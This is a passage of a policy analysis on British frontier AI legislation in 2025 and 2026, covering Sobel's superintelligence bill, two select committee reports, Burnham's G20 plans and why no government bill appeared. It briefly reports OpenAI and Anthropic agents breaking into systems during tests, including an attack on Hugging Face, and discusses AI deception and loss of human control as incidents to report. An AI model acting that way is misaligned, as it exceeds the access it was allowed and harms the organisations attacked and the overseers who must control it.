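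This is a reasonable objection to relying on a British ban alone, but a weaker one to the whole bill, because Sobel agreed that no country could deal with superintelligence by itself and had therefore included a duty to seek a treaty. It also doesn't explain why ministers couldn't make testing compulsory for models sold in Britain. AISI's work on Astra showed what it could do when a developer cooperated. A week later, Anthropic made headlines for being unwilling to do so.

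### "Effectively banned" already

Narayan made a bolder claim at Labour's autumn conference, that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" based on the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

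John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. Narayan was describing the practical difficulty and expense of licensing the enormous amount of text that a frontier model needs. A developer that trains without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners of the material but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

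Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest the British courts had come to testing the question. Getty accused Stability of copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped that part of its claim. A developer can apparently avoid Narayan's ban by training abroad.

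Treating copyright as a ban on superintelligence has other problems. Copyright applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, so a company that could afford the licences could lawfully build the most dangerous system in the world, while a hobbyist could be sued for training a harmless poetry generator on somebody else's poems. A future system might not use the transformer design at all. And because copyright law is meant to protect authors, an author can remove the obstacle by agreeing to a licence fee.

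The government was also trying to remove one of the obstacles Narayan relied on, because it wanted more data centres in Britain, and each new one would weaken his ban. It had considered loosening the other obstacle when it backed a copyright opt-out for developers in December 2024, but by March 2026 it no longer had a preferred option. His point about infrastructure was fairer as a description of 2026, since few people expected a British company to build superintelligence that year, but a shortage of electricity did not make building it illegal.

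If Narayan was right, a simple ban would have placed very little burden on the country. A better reason for rejecting Sobel's bill than the one he gave is that even unnecessary laws create work for lawyers, and the bill's broad rules on precursors would have created a lot of it.

### Developers who asked for rules

The companies made it harder for ministers to argue that regulation would drive the industry away. In September OpenAI called for national AI safety laws, with independent assessments and rules on when development should slow down or stop. It wanted the rules to focus on the biggest developers, according to TechRadar's *Britain’s lawmakers have started calling for AI regulation*. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised something close to this. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, auditing, independent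 evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

The companies had obvious commercial reasons to support mandatory testing. A developer worth hundreds of billions of pounds can pay for independent testing far more easily than a new competitor can, and one that already tests its models would like its rivals to have to do the same. Their support still suggests that mandatory testing would not be an impossible burden. It doesn't settle which tests Parliament should require, and MPs would be unwise to let OpenAI write them.

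None of this meant that the companies supported Sobel's bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, a report on the American bill, contrasted OpenAI's plan to raise limits on AI's intelligence gradually, as safety techniques improve, with Sanders's wish to prohibit superintelligence permanently. The companies differed from Sobel in the same way. Their position was closer to Jones's, and closer still to the kind of law on frontier developers that Peter Kyle had once described to a select committee. Sobel also chaired the human rights committee, which asked for a much broader AI law that September.

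### Friday 13 November

The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, one of the Fridays for private members' bills. It is unclear what happened that day, and the press does not seem to have reported a debate or a vote. MPs may well have run out of time before reaching the bill, or one of them may have objected. If Parliament still had no printed text, the bill could not have gone ahead.

Even a successful second reading would have left Sobel needing a money resolution from the government, because somebody would have to pay his inspectors.

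## Two committees ask for a law and the prime minister turns to the G20, September to December 2026

Alex Sobel, whose bill to ban superintelligence was waiting for a debate, also chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights. On 14 September, six days after he introduced the bill, the committee published a report calling for much broader AI legislation. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report asking for a law aimed mainly at the riskiest systems. By convention, ministers had to answer both reports in writing, which they had never had to do for ControlAI's statement.

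### Why agreement on a committee counts

The government responds to a petition on Parliament's website once it has 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider it for debate at 100,000. The people who sign it already agree with it, and those who disagree have no say in the wording.

Members of a select committee question witnesses on different sides, often including the companies they may want to regulate. The chair then puts forward a draft, and the members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Any member can propose a change and force a vote, and the committee's published minutes show how each member voted. If nobody votes against the report, ministers can't easily dismiss it as the work of one party or a few enthusiasts. Members sometimes reach agreement by putting off the hardest question, and the human rights committee left an important question to a public consultation.

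Both committees were cross-party. The human rights committee has six members from each House, who "come from different political traditions", its chair told a hearing. Labour had a majority on the business committee, but the Conservative John Cooper and the Liberal Democrat Charlie Maynard attended its July hearing with ministers. So did Chris Bloore, a Labour MP who had co-sponsored Sobel's kill switch amendment.

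It is less certain that either report was unanimous. The human rights committee did not claim unanimity in its press release, and press coverage of the two reports mentioned no dissenting member. A serious split would probably have made the news, but a lost vote over one paragraph might not have. It is therefore safer to call both reports "cross-party" than "unanimous".

### What the human rights committee found

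The MPs and peers began their inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protected human rights from AI. They received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, where they heard from Google, Meta, Microsoft, regulators and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

Most of the harms they described were already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Other systems flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause or scanned people's faces in public without their consent. The committee concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy.

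The main gap it found can be seen in the case of the supermarket whose hiring software, built by a British vendor on an American laboratory's model, unfairly marks down women. The Equality Act 2010 forbids the supermarket to discriminate. But the act may not cover the vendor or the laboratory, because they supply other businesses rather than the public, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The Human Rights Act 1998 covers none of the three companies, because it applies only to public authorities. The vendor's and the laboratory's contracts may also exclude their liability. British law makes producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, but this covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

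A rejected applicant might never learn that the supermarket had used AI. If she did, she would struggle to show how the software had reached its decision, and taking a company to court is expensive.

The committee concluded that the law put most of the responsibility on the businesses that use AI, though the developers were often better placed to prevent harm. This is a fair criticism, since a supermarket that uses an American model can't retrain it. But the supermarket chose the tool, and it knows more than the developer about the job it's used for. The committee accepted that every company in the supply chain should have some duties, and wanted these to depend on the company's role and the seriousness of the risk.

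The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, was less worried about the existing law. It told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). Its view carries some weight because it would have to make the law work, but the comment was about privacy and data protection and did not address discrimination by a software vendor.

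### The bill and the regulator it proposed

The committee made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). The central one was for an AI bill that would sort systems by risk. Parliament would ban a few uses. Other systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, and low-risk systems would have few requirements.

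The applicant in the example would gain more from this than from Lord Holmes's 2023 bill. The supermarket would have to tell her that it had used AI to make a significant decision about her. If the decision was automated, she would be entitled to enough information to challenge it. The supermarket couldn't avoid this by having a manager approve the software's list without looking at it, because the committee wanted the law to state that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" was not enough.

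She could then complain to a new, independent AI oversight body, which could order a remedy without her facing prohibitive costs. The body would also test systems, investigate companies, issue mandatory codes of practice and keep a public record of incidents. It could block a product's sale or order its withdrawal if the risks were unacceptable.

This is a lot for one organisation to do. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and law, and might impose the same rules on all of them. The committee wanted the new body to coordinate responses across sectors, which suggests the specialist regulators would stay. But the new body would still have to judge high-risk systems in every field, so it would need either a large expert staff or a lot of help from those regulators.

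### Superintelligence among the prohibited uses

The committee proposed banning certain uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data. It also proposed banning the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that might be able to escape effective human control.

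That last item overlaps with Sobel's bill, but the committee gave it little publicity. The press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, lists subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as examples of what to ban but leaves out superintelligence. Sobel, commenting as chair, said the report was "fundamentally" about people knowing when AI was involved in decisions about them and being able to get redress.

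The proposed ban may be broader than the one in his bill. Several leading companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence, which would need only roughly human abilities. An unqualified ban would make their central aim illegal in Britain, even if the system could never defeat the police or the army. The committee left the details of all the prohibitions to a public consultation, so its members endorsed a ban in principle without having to agree on which systems it would cover.

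The committee's inquiry began more than a year before Sobel's bill, and Lord Alton was still chairing it in October 2025. This is evidence against the suspicion that Sobel used his role on the committee to promote his bill. However, four of the ten members at a hearing that month were on ControlAI's list of supporters. A committee with different members might have written the same chapters on discrimination and privacy but would have been less likely to recommend a ban on superintelligence.

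The report was mainly about human rights, and only a small part of it dealt specifically with frontier developers. One recommendation in that part was to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for testing. Peter Kyle had promised the statutory footing in 2024. Mandatory testing would have settled whether a developer could refuse, a question ministers had answered inconsistently since then.

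The committee also asked for a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain had already signed. The convention is the first legally binding treaty on AI.

The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam and colleagues. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed "with no commitments", which could mean that the government replied without committing to anything or that it didn't reply at all. Privacy International and other organisations wrote to Burnham and Narayan to complain. Sobel accused the government of showing no urgency, and said that if it waited to see what happened in such a fast-moving industry, it would notice the growing risks too late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

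### The business committee calls in the developers

The business committee had expected to finish taking evidence before the summer. On 8 July its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, welcomed Narayan and two other ministers to the "final panel in our inquiry on artificial intelligence", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). (The committee took its longer name later, when a new department combined business and science.) After that session, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their agents.

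By late September the MPs had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, they planned to ask whether the law should require companies to submit models for independent testing before deployment, and whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by AI systems and loss of human control.

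Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its own model has met it, so two companies could honestly give the same assurance and release models with very different levels of risk.

Former employees gave a less reassuring account, questioning the industry's safety culture and describing commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. Former employees can have grievances, and the companies would presumably dispute some of this. Outsiders could not reliably check either account because independent evaluators had no guaranteed access to the models.

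### Ten weaknesses

*Guardrails for growth*, the committee's November report, lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. In the summary by SCL, they come to roughly this:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No authority has a legal right of access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims don't need independent verification.
4. There are too few controls on training, testing, containment and the use of models inside the companies that build them.
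5. Developers can deploy a high-risk system without a safety assessment that outsiders have examined.
6. They don't have to report incidents or near misses.
7. No authority has adequate power to restrict or stop unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models whose release nobody can reverse.
9. Liability rules are inadequate, and so are the routes to redress for people who suffer harm.
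10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The fourth weakness was a fairly new concern for British legislators, who had mostly discussed checks before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered the attack. The MPs therefore wanted safeguards to apply during development as well.

The eighth mainly concerns models that anyone can download. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve thousands of copies stored on other people's computers. A power to suspend the service is therefore nearly useless for these models, and any check has to come before release.

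### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

A developer that wanted to release a designated high-risk model in Britain would have to provide evidence for its safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could require independent verification of the claims, and could delay or forbid the release. If the model later gained a significant new ability, or the developer weakened its safeguards, it would need a fresh assessment. The developer would have to report incidents, and the regulator could suspend the service if nobody could control the risk. The regulator could also pause high-risk training and testing, though in practice only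 where the work was within reach of British law.

Keeping this regulator separate from AISI would make it easier for developers to stay candid with AISI's testers. But two public bodies would then be recruiting from the small number of people who understand frontier models, and AISI's work already depended on attracting them.

The business committee's bill was much closer to what Labour had promised in 2024 than the human rights committee's was. Most of it probably wouldn't apply to a shop using hiring software. But it would go well beyond Kyle's plan to put the companies' voluntary commitments into law, because the regulator could overrule a company's judgement that its model was safe.

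The MPs asked ministers to introduce the bill in the next parliamentary session. The current session had opened in May 2026, so on a normal timetable that meant about the middle of 2027 at the earliest. The government's reply to the report was due in January 2027, going by the usual two-month deadline.

### Growth as a reason to regulate

The business committee argued that regulation would help the economy grow, whereas ministers had often treated it as a possible threat to investment. Using OECD productivity estimates, the committee calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if businesses adopted it. It argued that small firms in particular might hold back from a technology they didn't trust and couldn't test, and that effective safeguards would give them the confidence to adopt it.

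The £400 billion figure is the top of the committee's range. Britain's economy was worth roughly £3 trillion a year, so it would mean about 13% more output, or a little over one percentage point of extra growth every year for a decade, nearly doubling the country's recent growth rate. More importantly, it estimates the gain from AI rather than from regulation. To count any of it in favour of the bill, the committee would need to show that fear of unsafe AI is holding businesses back more than cost, lack of skills or doubt that the tools are useful. A developer might also launch its models later in Britain to avoid the new checks, which would slow adoption.

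The committee made a more modest economic argument, which is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast for the whole economy. It saw AISI's reputation as the basis for an export industry in AI assurance, the business of testing systems and vouching for them. A legal requirement for independent verification would give British testing firms customers at home, and they could then sell the same service abroad. The industry would be far smaller than £400 billion.

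The business committee tried to give Treasury ministers a reason to think that a bill would pay for itself. The human rights committee dealt with growth by quoting a witness who said that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights". That sentence will appeal to people who already agree with it, but it gives a Treasury minister no economic reason to support a bill.

### Burnham at the United Nations

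Burnham was already presenting AI safety as a matter for international diplomacy well before the business committee reported. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its G20 presidency to work towards one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI.

The prime minister didn't sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control and for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had backed it, but the United States and China had not. Darren Jones, the former Cabinet Office minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and saw no reason not to join them. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, who had not signed ControlAI's statement, planned to use his party conference speech to call for a global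 treaty to pause superintelligent AI and an international agency to stop anyone developing it recklessly.

Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. His opposition was a serious problem for Burnham's plan because the G20 customarily works by consensus, although no strict rule requires it.

Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that British officials expected full visibility of new models and had also threatened AI companies with domestic legislation to ensure transparency. Such a threat can work without a bill if the companies believe one might follow.

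### The hearing on 30 November

The Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs, regularly questions the prime minister. Byrne and Chi Onwurah were both present for Keir Starmer's session in March, according to its *Work of the Prime Minister* (2026). When Burnham appeared on 30 November, the Department for Work and Pensions had just taken some services offline because of a cyberattack.

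Burnham told the chairs that investigators did not yet know who was responsible but that the attack had involved AI tools. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, IBTimes UK reported. He did not break down the reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from more attacks rather than from victims getting better at noticing AI.

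The same afternoon, at Burnham's request, AISI published its letter briefing him on the growing risks. AISI warned that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm, but it described the pace of progress as "highly uncertain". Burnham was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human involvement. He said this had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that the world was at a "tipping point" (Associated Press (2026)).

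"Tipping point" was stronger than the institute's own wording, but the letter still changed the argument in Westminster. In January, a minister had told peers that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable. By the end of the year, the government's own testers were warning about losing control, and the prime minister was repeating their warning to MPs. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd thought the letter and the cyberattack had finally got Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and that taking so long reflected poorly on him.

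### Four guardrails and a compact

10 Downing Street set out four guardrails on which Burnham wanted urgent international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

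The second and third guardrails closely resemble the business committee's demands for incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham's versions leave out the penalties and don't specify what happens if the experts decide that a model is dangerous. The first could justify a ban on superintelligence, a licensing system, or just better monitoring. The fourth is an aspiration that almost any company would say it already shares.

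Burnham hoped that G20 leaders would agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they met in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI was to publish details of new technical standards for countries to discuss. Burnham also offered other governments AISI's expertise. This was probably his best bargaining tool, since AISI's budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's figures. But a G20 compact would not be legally binding, and Trump had already rejected the idea behind it.

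At home, Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee that he would chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who settle policy for the whole government, so this one could agree the contents of a frontier AI bill. Downing Street said the committee would unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely, but did not mention legislation.

The government had also put another £500 million in the Budget towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street didn't say how much of this would go to AISI. The only bill it promised to pass was the cyber security bill, with an amendment committing ministers to review whether its rules should cover government services. Burnham's officials had threatened the companies with a law two months earlier, but he now asked them to be transparent.

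### What he gave them

The table compares the main requests from the committees and campaigners with what Burnham had announced by 30 November.

| Request | Who made it | Burnham's response |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI safety on the G20 agenda | Sobel | Yes, at the top |
| Publish detailed G20 objectives within three months | Business committee | Partly: he gave four aims and a summit date, but no full list of milestones or responsible ministers |
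| Make developers report incidents | Business committee | Moved to international talks |
| Have independent experts verify safety claims | Business committee | Moved to international talks, with voluntary help from AISI meanwhile |
| Seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence | Sobel and the September letter | No ban, but he wanted talks on the principle of human control |
| Require developers to submit models to AISI | Human rights committee | No legal duty; the government promised more money for testing |
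| Create an AI regulator | Both committees | No answer |
| Allow a regulator to pause training or block a release | Business committee | No answer |
| Introduce an AI bill | Both committees | No answer |

Ministers still had until about February to send the business committee the G20 objectives. The committee had also warned them not to let the pursuit of an international agreement delay safeguards at home. On Burnham's timetable, world leaders would not agree a compact until almost a year after the hearing, and Parliament would then need to pass a law before anyone could enforce the compact against a developer in Britain.

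Ministers could have drafted duties on incident reporting and independent checks without waiting for the summit, while negotiating for the same duties abroad. A British law already in progress might have helped them persuade other countries. By the end of the hearing, Burnham had neither ruled out nor promised this approach.

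## Why the pressure did not produce a government bill

By early December 2026, no government had announced a frontier AI bill with a title, draft text or date. The closest any had come was the King's Speech of July 2024, when Labour said it would "seek to establish" such a law. On 30 November 2026, Downing Street promised to pass the cyber security bill and mentioned no separate AI bill. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home. That left room for a later bill, but no minister had promised one.

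Ministers had meanwhile tabled an amendment to the cyber security bill on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so that the government could find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. The details would follow in secondary legislation.

People read the new clause very differently. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thought it would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. In *Cyber security*, Miller described a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which somebody lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write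 to her. Even on Smith's reading, the clause reaches developers only through the essential services that use their models, so it isn't the law Labour promised in 2024.

There are at least seven explanations for the missing bill. Ranked by the evidence for them, they are:

1. The campaign had little leverage. The numbers are on record.
2. Ministers put growth first and didn't want to upset Washington. They said the first part in public, but the second rests mostly on unnamed sources.
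3. A narrow bill turned into a comprehensive one. This is well documented but explains only part of the delay.
4. Voters cared about other things more. The evidence is indirect.
5. AI companies had far more access to ministers than anyone else did. The meetings are on record, but their effect is inference.
6. Ministers and prime ministers kept changing. The dates mostly don't fit.
7. The advocates disagreed with one another. They did, but there is little sign that it stopped a bill.

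The order is a judgement, since no minister has published an account of why the government dropped the bill Peter Kyle described in 2024.

### Few votes and no rebellion

If the problem was a lack of leverage, ministers should have made concessions only where members could do them political harm, and that is roughly what they did. Peers who defeated the government five times over copyright got a legal deadline for reports. Supporters of a frontier AI law never defeated the government because they never got a vote.

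Supporters of binding regulation would probably have lost a vote. The 25 Labour MPs on ControlAI's list were less than a third of the rebels the campaign needed, and none of them had publicly threatened to vote against the government over AI. Even the Liberal Democrats' clause on digital sovereignty, which had the whole party's backing, had lost heavily in June, as Valerie Vaz MP recorded.

About half of the campaign's Westminster supporters sat in the Lords. They could help defeat the government there, but only on a suitable bill, and for most of this period there wasn't one. The cyber security bill reached the Lords in June 2026. By the autumn, peers had proposed statutory powers for AISI and a kill switch of their own, and ministers then tabled the October clause. Pressure from peers appears to have led to the clause, though the timing may be a coincidence. Miller thought people widely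 saw the attack on Hugging Face as the reason for it, and by then ministers had plenty of cause to worry about AI agents regardless of pressure from the Lords.

Weak leverage leaves much unexplained about why the government produced no bill. Labour put binding regulation in its manifesto when nobody was threatening to rebel over it, and Kyle promised a law in November 2024, before ControlAI's campaign in Parliament had got going. Ministers therefore didn't need pressure to want a bill. The lack of pressure explains why they could abandon the idea with little political risk, but something else must have made them want to abandon it.

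### Growth and Washington

The most likely reason is economic growth. MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, the day after ControlAI announced its hundredth supporter. The minister who replied said the government's approach to AI laws would "balance growth and safety", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). He promoted a sovereign AI unit with almost £500 million to invest. His most concrete legal proposal was an "AI growth lab", which would relax existing regulations, under supervision, for firms trying out new products.

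The technology department had said much the same in early 2025, and one unnamed Labour source had said ministers feared a bill would put off AI companies. A member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights later told a witness that critics accused the government's AI plan of "prioritising innovation at the cost of effective regulation", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

Labour's 2024 manifesto both made growth the party's first mission and promised binding regulation. Ministers seem to have begun treating the two aims as conflicting only over the winter of 2024–25, and Donald Trump's return to office is an obvious reason for the change.

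The timing is fairly consistent with that explanation. Kyle made his clearest promise the day after the American election. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and by 10 February ministers would no longer say that a consultation was coming "shortly". Later that month, unnamed Labour sources said the government wanted to stay in line with Washington.

The record for 2026 is more mixed. Burnham called for global AI standards at the United Nations hours after Trump had rejected any global scheme, and British officials threatened AI companies, most of them American, with domestic legislation. Neither action would be likely if Burnham was mainly afraid of Trump. But Burnham did not sign the Finnish-led declaration on compulsory testing, which the United States had not backed.

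Besides imposing tariffs, Washington can cut off Britain's access to AI models for testing. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the latest American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that AISI had resumed its tests, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government's whole frontier AI policy depends on that access, so it has a practical reason to avoid an argument with Washington. This is an inference, because no minister has given it as a reason for not introducing a bill.

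### A bill that kept growing

The frontier measures had already stalled when Kyle abandoned his narrow bill for a comprehensive one in June 2025, which suggests that his decision was not what stopped them. In February a senior source had said there were no "hard proposals", and the consultation planned for the spring had not opened.

The decision to cover copyright in the bill explains the following year better. Ministers could hardly have drafted the copyright clauses without deciding what those clauses should do, and by March 2026 they no longer had a preferred copyright policy. The King's Speech two months later did not include an AI bill. It is an inference that ministers left it out for this reason.

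There were respectable arguments for a wider law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that existing regulators needed much more money, expertise and power, which a law aimed at a few laboratories would not give them. But it suggested that ministers could start with a narrow safety bill if they published a roadmap for the rest of their plans alongside it. The narrow bill would build up regulators' capacity and the science of testing frontier models. Ministers could have taken that advice in 2025 and left copyright for later.

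Some supporters of a law also proposed steps that would have slowed it down. In a short Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes argued again for a cross-sector AI bill. Another peer wanted to "go further" and have a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on the bill's proposals before Parliament considered it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer had sat on the committee that did this for the Communications Act 2003. This is a good way to improve a complicated law, but it takes months, and the committee can't start until ministers have proposals for it to examine.

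### Popular when a pollster asks

YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025 and found 87% support for proof of safety before release, a figure ControlAI's staff quoted in their briefings. ControlAI was campaigning for such a law, but the majority is too large for that to matter much. The bigger problem is that YouGov named a safeguard and asked whether people liked it, so the result can't show how many would have thought of AI if nobody had brought it up.

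Ipsos's Issues Index is more relevant to a minister. Each month Ipsos asks roughly 1,000 adults to name the most important issue facing Britain, and then any others, without giving them a list. Immigration, the economy and the NHS dominated the answers in 2025, and far fewer people named AI. An MP could therefore ignore the 87% with little fear of losing votes.

Burnham arrived with much the same priorities. In July 2026, according to The Week, the Financial Times described AI as "largely peripheral" for him while he concentrated on the cost of living and similar domestic issues. AI agents then attacked real organisations, and a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. By December Burnham had taken personal charge of AI, and a Politico writer thought Downing Street felt it needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue".

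That sequence suggests public attention does move ministers. Burnham announced a cabinet committee and a plan for the G20, but greater attention had not yet produced a bill. The lack of a bill so soon is not a fair test of the explanation, because even a keen government would struggle to announce a properly worked-out one within days of a cyberattack.

### What 530 meetings can prove

Ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry and pro-AI organisations between October 2024 and December 2025, according to lgonza and a co-author. The technology department accounted for 314, or about five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

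The figures come from departments' published lists of meetings and from the official register of consultant lobbyists, which shows firms working for 12 AI organisations. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three firms. The figures leave out special advisers, informal conversations and most of the work of companies' own lobbyists, so the true total was higher.

The paper comes from allies of ControlAI who want donors to fund the group, but it is fairly careful about the limits of the data. It notes that ministers are supposed to meet the businesses they deal with, and that comparing companies' meetings with ministers to a campaign that mostly briefs backbenchers isn't like for like.

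"AI-related" can also cover a data centre in Wales or a contract for NHS software, so the total is not a count of meetings about regulation. The ratio is also not compared with one for another industry. A technology department will mostly meet technology companies, and 8.7 to 1 might be normal for a department that deals with farming or banking. Without that comparison, the ratio shows whose problems ministers heard about most, but it can't show that companies persuaded them not to legislate.

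The companies' access seems not to have been decisive, since they largely failed to get what they wanted on copyright. Developers favoured the opt-out that ministers proposed in December 2024, but by March 2026 the government had stopped backing it. Some leading developers also publicly supported mandatory safety rules by the autumn of 2026, and Kyle's bill, as he described it, would have required little more of them than they had already promised. They may have privately preferred no law at all, but there is no documentary evidence that they pressed ministers to drop this one.

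In the December 2025 debate, one MP predicted that lobbyists would defeat a British law as they had defeated a California bill that four in five Americans supported (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)). California's legislature passed that bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lobbying can weaken a bill and delay it by a year, but it didn't prevent a law in the companies' home state, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a government that wanted one.

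### New ministers, same answer

Changes of leadership do not explain why the bill first stalled. It had already slipped twice when Kyle, the minister who had promised it, left the technology department in September 2025. Starmer was still prime minister when the King's Speech omitted it in May 2026, two months before Burnham replaced him.

The changes of minister probably did not help, since a new minister has to learn the subject and can treat an old promise as someone else's. Responsibility for AI also moved between departments, and by October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was setting out policy that the technology department would once have announced.

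The lack of a bill looks more like a policy than a result of reshuffles, because Kanishka Narayan was AI minister under both prime ministers and gave similar answers throughout. In February 2026 he rejected special rules on AI incidents in the cyber security bill. At Labour's conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", almost the same words Lord Leong had used to peers in February.

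### What the advocates disagreed about

| Proposal | Target | Regulator | Main powers | Does it ban anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes bill (2023, 2025) | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | New AI Authority | Ministers could require AI officers, audits, labels and records of training data | No |
| ControlAI statement (from 2024) | "The most powerful AI systems" | None named | None named | No, though ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence |
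| New clause 12 (March 2026) | Data centres and the AI systems in them | None; the Secretary of State decides | Emergency shutdown, drills, six-monthly reports | No |
| Sobel bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence and its precursors | Home Secretary, with inspectors | Inspect, test, suspend work, prosecute | Yes: superintelligence, and AI research by AI without human approval |
| Human rights committee (September 2026) | AI of all kinds, sorted by risk | New oversight body, with AISI testing powerful models | Approve high-risk systems, order remedies, withdraw products | Yes: some uses, and very powerful AI that might escape human control |
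| Business committee (November 2026) | Designated high-risk systems | New regulator, separate from AISI | Verify safety claims, pause training, prohibit a release, suspend a service | No general ban |

The six proposals differ in whom they would regulate and how. A café would have had duties under the Holmes bill but not under Sobel's amendment. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the text of new clause 12, covers only shutdowns, whereas the regulator proposed by the business committee would spend most of its time checking evidence before a release.

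Even people who wanted roughly the same law disagreed about who should enforce it. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* claimed that "everyone involved knows what needs to be done" and called for AISI to become a statutory body with regulatory powers. The business committee instead asked for a regulator that Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* described as "distinct from AISI".

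Ministers did cite one disagreement when Baroness Lloyd told peers in January 2026 that people could not agree on what superintelligence was or whether anyone could build it. But most of the proposals in the table came long after the first delays. In late 2024 the government's one plan was to put AISI and the companies' commitments into law. Hardly any advocate of regulation would have opposed it, and many would have voted for it even though they thought it too weak.

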